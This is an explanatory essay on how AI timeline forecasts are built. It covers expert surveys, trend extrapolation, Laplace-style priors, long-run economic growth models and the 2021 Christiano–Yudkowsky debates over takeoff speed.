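# How forecasts of AI timelines depend on historical analogies and chosen indicators

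## How a forecast of AI timelines is put together

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Most forecasters express it as a probability distribution, which might give a 25 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by a later one. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Other forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The dates matter because they affect how long governments, companies and safety researchers think they have to prepare. People who see the same public evidence give dates decades apart, largely because they disagree about which past events AI resembles and which measurements are decisive.

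### Who expects what, as of late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given even odds that "minimal AGI" will exist by 2028. He was still comfortable with that estimate in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

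Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory with Legg, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, two to three years from October 2026. He gave that estimate in the interview on which Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* is based. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes.

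The two founders probably disagree, although their forecasts sound alike. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, two to six years after the window Hassabis gives for something similar. Hassabis's forecast has also changed quickly. In December 2025 he was saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of short timelines, quotes Hassabis's January 2026 definition, which included inventing a new genre of art and even the bodily control of elite athletes. Marcus accepts that definition and expects no AGI this decade. It's hard to tell how much of Hassabis's shift reflects progress and how much reflects a less demanding definition.

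*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives forecasts at the later end of the range, collected from a panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

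Those two dates need some unpacking. The panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could lag behind the thing itself. The dates are also conditional on that happening before 2100, to which both groups gave 80 percent. For the experts, the conditional distribution has 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the unconditional even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it mixes medians from separate questions.)

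At the other extreme, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, and 22.3 percent said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 24.3 percent expected AGI within two years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. All respondents worked from the same definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training.

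### The parts of a forecast

Most timelines contain five things, stated or implied: a defined event, a starting probability, an indicator with a growth rate, a threshold for that indicator, and a rule for revising the forecast. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, includes nearly all of them. The event is AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The indicator is the time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The research group METR measures it, and it has grown exponentially. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance of the event by 2027, 50 percent by 2034, and 75 percent by 2045, and he thinks the trend crosses human-level performance near the early end of that range.

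The trend alone gives a date close to 2027. The later dates come from doubts that the trend will continue. Progress may stall, AI may lack some kind of memory that current workarounds can't supply, or computing power may run short around 2028. But AI might also speed up its own development, which would make the date earlier. Alexander calls this possibility one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

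The arithmetic that turns an indicator into a date is short. An indicator that multiplies by the same factor every year stands, after t years, at its present level times that factor to the power t. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

t = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose that AI can now manage software projects of 1,000 lines, that this figure doubles every year, and that a forecaster puts human-level engineering at 64,000 lines. Then the forecast is t = log(64) / log(2) = 6 years. A colleague who thinks the threshold is eight times as high gets 9 years. Another, who keeps the original threshold but believes the figure quadruples every year, gets 3 years.

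Getting the threshold wrong by some multiple moves the forecast date by a fixed number of years, while getting the growth rate wrong stretches or shrinks the whole wait. The threshold matters less when growth is faster. With yearly quadrupling, the eightfold dispute over the threshold changes the forecast by only a year and a half. The exact definition of human-level AI therefore matters more to people who expect slow progress.

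Forecasting models often use one indicator to estimate another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's original model set the threshold for this coder in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Nobody knows directly how much effective compute such a coder needs, so the forecasters estimated it from time horizons. An error in reading the time horizon therefore carries over into the compute threshold.

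The starting probability, or prior, is what a forecaster believes before considering a given piece of evidence. It usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that AI is assumed to belong to. Alexander uses one when he asks how long AI will take to spread once it is capable enough. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, and he gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. Someone who compared AI to electric motors or smartphones instead would start from a different number.

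Forecasters can then update with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the prior odds of AGI by some date are 1 to 4, and the evidence is three times likelier if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. In practice forecasters do this intuitively, and one indicator can outweigh the rest. Until the autumn of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timelines, gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team with no AI. Then METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines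 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every author now thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Bayes' rule also implies that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next update, since they should already have made any change they can predict. Named forecasters, however, seem to have moved back and forth together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), in 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, in 2025 nearly all the movement was toward later dates, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. They may have been responding reasonably to shared news, or they may have overreacted together.

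### How much the question alone moves the date

The best evidence on definitions comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 wave, whose 2,778 participants had all published at top AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

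An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it seems that they can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. A newer survey wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, has the same unexpected gap between the dates as the earlier ones. Its figures here come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

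| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Changing the wording from "tasks" to "occupations" moves the forecast date for machine intelligence by at least 56 years, while eight years of AI progress, including the release of ChatGPT, moved it by 19 years.

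Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the machine-intelligence question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. These earlier questions may have made them think of the obstacles. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupations", or may slip into thinking about adoption despite the instructions.

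A second framing effect comes from the format of the question. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the answers implied a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crosses 50 percent, rather than taking the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

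AI Impacts designed its survey carefully. It tested its questions on people who thought aloud while answering, and kept the wording nearly identical from wave to wave, as the survey's leader explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But most respondents probably have no settled date in mind for the questions to uncover. With the question held constant, the shift between waves is better evidence than the dates from any one wave, though even the shifts are erratic. The full-automation date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier again. The newest answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the 1,580 people who gave them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in its review of the field that experts have no track record on AGI in particular,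 which makes calibration difficult.

### Arrival and takeoff

When AI will reach human level is a separate question from how takeoff will go, takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. On the continuous view, often called slow takeoff, slightly weaker systems have large effects years before the most powerful ones arrive. On the discontinuous view, or fast takeoff, AI may go from modest to overwhelming impact with little in between.

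Survey respondents seem to treat as separate questions when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and how fast AI will improve afterwards. In 2023, the median participant gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. In 2016, the answers were 10 and 50 percent, even though the forecast arrival date moved 14 years earlier between the two surveys.

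A person's view of AI takeoff limits what they can consistently believe about timelines. Suppose someone holds that AI with large economic effects must come at least four years before AI that transforms everything. If they see no such effects today, they can rule out transformation within four years, and each further year without those effects moves the earliest possible date back by a year. Someone who believes in discontinuous takeoff can't set an earliest date this way, because they would expect to see no large economic effects whether transformation was one year away or thirty. The threshold formula also depends on a view of takeoff, because it assumes that growth continues steadily up to the threshold. If the last step is an insight that nobody has had yet, the current level of an indicator is little help in estimating how much progress remains.

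A forecast of when AGI will arrive also constrains how gradual the takeoff can be. If AGI in Hassabis's sense is two to three years away, either its large early effects are already under way or there won't be much of a gradual run-up. Slow adoption complicates this, because very capable AI can have little visible effect on the economy until regulators and employers adapt to it. Anyone who argues from the absence of early effects has to specify which effects they expect and how soon after the capability those effects should appear.

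### The 2021 debates

The fullest public argument over these questions took place in chatrooms in the autumn of 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, invited researchers from other groups to argue with its staff. According to the page for *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger edited and posted the logs. But MIRI deliberately left them raw, so they contain tangents and half-finished thoughts.

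The main opponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined several sessions. Richard Ngo, Nate Soares, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and Rohin Shah took part in others.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first argued about "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano's 2018 essay defending continuous takeoff. Yudkowsky criticized it on September 14, 2021, and the two debated it live that day and the next. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano held that systems like the language model GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology, and that scaling them up over the coming decades would increase their impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once someone worked it out, the result would probably come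 as a surprise and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

Cotra joined them on September 20 and 21, and again from September 22 to 24, when the group discussed why early prototypes should have little impact. A looser discussion of technology forecasting ran from September 23 to October 2. The dispute was mainly about takeoff, and neither side defended a particular year for AGI. In their own exchange, from October 19 to November 27, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked in part for near-term predictions on which they disagreed enough to bet. Arrival dates became the main subject in early December, when Yudkowsky published a fictional dialogue attacking Cotra's report, which estimated dates from the computing power of the brain. Holden Karnofsky replied on December 23, defending the report.

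## Base rates and long-run economic growth as starting points

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive without looking at any AI system. One way is to count the years researchers have spent trying to build it. Another is to extrapolate from thousands of years of world economic growth to when the next great acceleration is due. People often call such estimates outside views because they leave out how the technology would be built. They serve as priors, which forecasters should then update with evidence about actual AI systems.

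### Counting years of failure

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the probability of an event from its record alone. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of success and that, before the first trial, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the first n trials all fail, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

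Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance that the next 16 years, up to 2036, all end in failure is:

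65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves 16/81, or about 20 percent, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high because the rule starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. That assumption implies a 50 percent chance that the first year of AI research would produce AGI, and a 91 percent chance that the first ten years would. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have given much lower odds in 1956. The rule's results also depend on how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

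His alternative, the semi-informative prior, lets the forecaster choose the probability that the first trial succeeds, written as 1/N. Another setting controls how fast failures wear that probability down. At the value he mostly uses, which is also Laplace's, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The probability of success somewhere in the next m trials is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

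Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4 percent.

The whole drop from 20 to 4 percent comes from choosing 1/300, a number with little support. It implies that in 1956 there were even odds of AGI within 299 years. Davidson based it on comparisons with several reference classes, including the goals of whole scientific fields and notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

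The start date matters less than one might expect. At 1/300, a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 4.8 percent. A start in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 2.3 percent. A skeptic could choose 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to automate their work, and get 0.2 percent. But that calculation counts a year of the Stone Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the figure rises to 3.1 percent.

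What counts as a trial makes more difference. If a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, a fast-growing field gets through more trials per year. Davidson estimates that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, and this faster growth doubles his central figure. He also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. This raises the figure further, because computing was getting cheaper while spending on it rose sharply. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036.

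| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and leaves 10 percent for AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 8 percent, with a low estimate of 1 percent and a high estimate of 18 percent. The central estimate rises to only 20 percent by 2100.

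Further failure should lower these numbers, though slowly. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent. In the simple formula with yearly trials, there have been 70 failures by 2026 and ten years remain, which gives 10/379, or 2.6 percent. Nearly all of that drop comes from the shorter wait, since the chance over a fresh 16 years from 2026 is 16/385, still about 4.2 percent. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from six more years without it. For the same reason, decades of failure can't by themselves justify a figure as low as 1 percent for 2036. To reach that figure, a forecaster must have believed before AI research began that AGI would probably take many hundreds of years.

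The only inputs to Davidson's model are whether AGI exists and how much effort has gone into building it, so a system that can do half of all office work counts as one more failure. Forecasters have to account for such partial success afterwards, using Bayes' rule. An 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036 means odds of 8 to 92, so reaching even odds takes evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts Davidson's prior and still expects AGI within a few years needs evidence at least that strong. Claiming to have it isn't absurd, given what AI systems can now do, but the argument then rests almost entirely on that evidence.

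One objection is that the chance of success must have been lower in 1957 than in later years, when researchers had far more to build on. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. This raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two breakthroughs and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. The estimate rises because he kept the total probability for the first hundred years fixed, so lowering the probability in the early decades raises it in the later ones. The result also depends on having no idea how many breakthroughs remain. A forecaster who thinks that several are still missing would give a lower estimate.

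A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the method, goes further and calls the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that its probability tells us nothing about later trials. Davidson answers that we can drop the trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires. This resolves the mathematical objection but doesn't give a good reason to choose a first-trial probability of 1/300 over 1/50. His list of remaining work includes testing the method on technologies that people predicted in 1920.

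A comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes counting people instead of years. It argues that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AI arrives, the median such person lives only one doubling time before that point, so anyone asking the question should expect AI soon. Someone who reasoned this way in 1990 would have been wrong, although a defender can reply that most of the people who ever make the argument will be right.

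### Growth in steps

The record of world economic output goes back much further. In 10,000 BC, some 4 million people lived at subsistence level, on about $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, which puts world output at $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $74 trillion. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the early doublings probably took millennia, and the latest took 19 years. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration. If he is right, a forecast date for that acceleration is also a rough date for transformative AI.

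Economic growth is far faster now than it was before the Industrial Revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* explains that this could be the result of continuous acceleration or of the economy switching to a new mode of growth.

The economist Robin Hanson took the second view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He modeled world output as a sum of terms, each of which doubles at its own constant rate:

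output at time t = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here each D is a doubling time and each A sets the starting size of its term. A mode that starts tiny but doubles quickly has no visible effect for a long time, then dominates. Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for about two million BC.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the largest term |
|---|---|---|
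| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The 58-year mode seems to appear only because the switch to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried combining an old mode x with a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a higher a makes the switch sharper. This version fits slightly better with only three modes. The switch to farming is sharp, at a = 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The switch to industry is very slow, at a = 0.094, and the new mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years.

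Hanson predicted the next switch between growth modes by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. In a simple calculation, the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the three modes before it in his fit to world output, and so ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which mode is used. His preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. It also implies that the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks in the next mode. He concluded that a switch might come within the next century.

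Two or three past switches are too small a sample to support much. Two versions of one model, with almost identical errors, disagree about whether the next switch is decades away or overdue. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), an essay from the same year, uses a different argument, about the supply of investment, and puts the switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. The abstract of a later version of the growth-mode paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, which seems about right. That abstract puts the new mode's doubling time in days.

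### A curve that reaches infinity

If growth accelerates continuously, no separate modes are needed. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the equation for output y is:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

With B = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth, at the constant rate s. With B above 0, the solution is a hyperbolic curve:

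y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

Output goes to infinity as the time t approaches T. Roodman's data from 10,000 BC onward give B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. The remaining doublings are infinite in number, but together they take a finite time, about 2.2 times the length of the last completed doubling.

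The economic reason for such a curve is that ideas can be shared. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, just as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology as well makes the other three twice as productive, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest. In the next round all four inputs rise from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up as long as some output goes into better technology.

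Roodman added random shocks at every moment to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, then ran the model thousands of times. In one run from 10,000 BC, the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The probability that it never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. This estimate accounts for random shocks and imprecise fitting, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

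Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman reads the infinity in his model as a sign that the model breaks down somewhere and that the economy is unstable. When he lets growth use up natural resources in a related model, output collapses instead of exploding. A finite threshold is easier to interpret. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives even odds that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

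Whether growth accelerates in steps or along a smooth curve also affects what takeoff should look like. On Roodman's median path, world output after 2019 doubles in roughly nine years, then six, then four. It therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If Hanson is right and the next switch is as sharp as the one to farming, the economy could go from doubling in years to doubling in weeks with much less warning.

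### How far to trust the growth record

Estimates of ancient output are rough. Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so economists estimate output mainly from population, and the population estimates are partly guesswork. This probably doesn't matter much for the overall rise, because output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and getting the first figure wrong by a factor of two would add or remove only one doubling. The errors matter more for the shape of the curve. Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart, and they don't show whether growth in between was smooth or came in bursts.

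Hyperbolic forecasts also have a poor record. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population soon left that curve. Its growth rate peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and Roodman notes that it had halved by 2020. When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output, it exploded in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.8 percent for his four modes. (The comparison flatters the modes, which have eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three.)

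Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data before a given date and comparing its predictions with later output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, as Hanson's growth modes imply. Every figure since 1990 has been low relative to the predictions. On the model's median path from 2019, world output would double by about 2028, which requires growth of about 8 percent a year, far above the actual rate.

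This slowdown is the most serious objection, but Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the current one may be a pause of a century or so. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, since standard models produce it only if economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate.

A more specific reply says what went missing. If new ideas get steadily harder to find, it takes an exponentially growing population of researchers just to keep growth constant. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that growth has therefore had no reason to speed up since 1880. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas. In rich countries that loop has broken, because people now have fewer children as they get richer. AI could restore it. If machines can do the work of people,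 more output pays for more machines, which produce more output, as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains. (Coefficient Giving is the current name of Open Philanthropy.)

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this is sensitive to small changes in one exponent. Once machines replace labor, output depends only on capital raised to some power. If that power is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth stays finite. If it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Roodman partly answers this objection by estimating his exponent from data and finding it far from the value that gives steady growth. But most of those data come from the long period when more output still led to more people.

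AI may well be able to restart the loop, but if growth accelerates again only once AI can replace workers, the year of the explosion depends on when such AI arrives, and a curve fitted to historical output and population data can't predict that. The growth record is more useful for answering people who dismiss transformative AI because its effects would be unprecedented. Growth has sped up enormously before, and no settled theory explains why it has been roughly steady since 1900, so it would be hard to justify putting the chance of another acceleration near zero.

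### Hanson's survey of AI subfields

Hanson also tried an outside view based on AI research itself. Starting in 2012, he asked AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human level. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later extended to 2017) lists about 15 answers. The question is attractive because experts can answer it from what they have watched happen, without predicting anything.

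Most of the answers were 10 percent or less. The conversion into years below treats each answer as a share of the whole distance to human level and assumes a constant pace.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
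| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | 1% | 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

AI Impacts cautiously concluded that human-level ability across subfields would take more than a century. When it asked researchers about dates directly in its 2023 survey, the even-odds date was much earlier, 2047.

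The late dates come mostly from assuming a constant pace. Suppose a subfield has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years. At a constant speed, it needs another 380 years. If its speed doubles every 20 years, it needs about 68, and if its speed doubles every five years, it needs about 21. Hanson asked experts about acceleration, and early on only one reported any. But Kautz and two others reported acceleration in 2015 and 2016, as the methods behind today's systems were spreading.

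The extrapolation also assumes that each subfield must reach human level on its own, and it isn't complete until the slowest one does. In practice, large language models advanced many subfields at once. There was also no good way to measure how far each subfield had to go. The experts in constraint satisfaction said their programs had already passed human level, while people in neighboring fields put theirs at a few percent, and it's hard to know what a few percent of human-level reasoning would be.

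The forecast has failed badly for language. Cardie's answer implied human-level performance around 2093 and Kautz's around 2196. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that AI still had far to go on deeper question answering, which language models now do routinely. Husfeldt's estimate of 4,000 years for human-understandable explanation looks even worse, since models now generate explanations of almost anything on request, although these may not reflect how the models reached an answer. The estimates for robotics have held up better. Aaron Dollar put progress in robotic grasping at under 1 percent in 2014, and robots still fall well short of human hands. A forecaster who requires human-level ability in every subfield, including the physical ones, could therefore still wait a long time.

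## Comparing AI with past technologies

Forecasters can study how suddenly individual technologies became powerful, rather than how the whole economy grew. This helps them judge whether takeoff will be continuous, and much of the 2021 debate was about which technologies to study.

In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky on September 21, 2021, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels, genome sequencing or almost anything else. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that it would develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the outer limit of what was plausible, a case where someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

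Yudkowsky replied that the Wright Flyer, which first flew in 1903, was as good an example as the bomb. He had offered others in a debate with Christiano a week earlier, including the first nuclear reactor, Bitcoin, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected.

Christiano's argument depends on past technologies being informative about AI. Yudkowsky's only needs them to allow for a sudden jump, because he thinks AGI will be unlike anything before it. He said that if AGI were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he wouldn't be much more worried about it than about those.

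### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole industry, and Christiano accepted this description. An innovation here is something that works for the first time, such as the Wright Flyer, and is often built by a handful of people. An industry's performance measure, such as the cost per mile of air travel, combines the gains from thousands of people improving many parts of a product at once, so it tends to change smoothly even when single parts improve suddenly.

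Christiano thinks most important technologies start as innovations and only later become industries. The first version is bad, so it has little effect. By the time the technology matters, many people are working on it and progress has become predictable. For example, airplanes had to improve a lot on the Wright Flyer before they were important to anyone but enthusiasts.

In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra pointed out that Christiano and Yudkowsky were comparing AI to different moments in the history of the airplane. In Christiano's view, AI has already had its first flight, which may have been AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognizing images in 2012 drew the field to deep learning. AI is now in a period like the long stretch of engineering between the first flight and commercial airlines. In Yudkowsky's view, the history of AI so far is like the history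 of travel before 1903, and AGI will be the first flight. In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Nate Soares described the disagreement as whether researchers already have nearly all the fundamental insights that AGI requires and must now painstakingly scale them up, or are still missing some large ones.

The history of aviation is consistent with both gradual progress and a sudden jump, so it can't show which to expect from AI. It would help to know whether current AI already does a weaker version of what AGI would do. Language models now do such a wide range of paid work that it is harder to argue that all of today's AI is comparable to aviation before the first flight. But someone who thinks a crucial ability is still missing can accept that models do this work and still expect a jump when that ability arrives.

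The atomic bomb is harder for Christiano to fit into his pattern. Yudkowsky sarcastically suggested dismissing it too, since it arguably didn't change the outcome of the Second World War and someone could surely draw a smooth graph of destruction per dollar. Christiano partly agreed. The Manhattan Project cost tens of billions in today's money, and he thought it would have taken a few more years and a few tens of billions more before nuclear weapons gave significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the United States, which he estimated accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. By the same estimate, though, the project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that decisive technology will come from a small part of a large field.

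### The argument for small steps

Christiano's case against a sudden jump has three premises:

1. Valuable fields attract people and money.
2. Crowded fields improve in small steps, because somebody has already found the easy gains.
3. AI will be valuable, and therefore crowded, well before it is transformative.

If all three hold, a large jump just before transformative AI is unlikely. Christiano regards it as a strong empirical fact about technology that valuable things take a lot of work. He is less confident that high returns draw in more people, which he calls a slightly weaker fact about sociology. A project that spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year would surprise him, and one that spent $100 million and took over the world would surprise him even more. Research that returned ten times its cost would not, if someone had picked the example because it worked.

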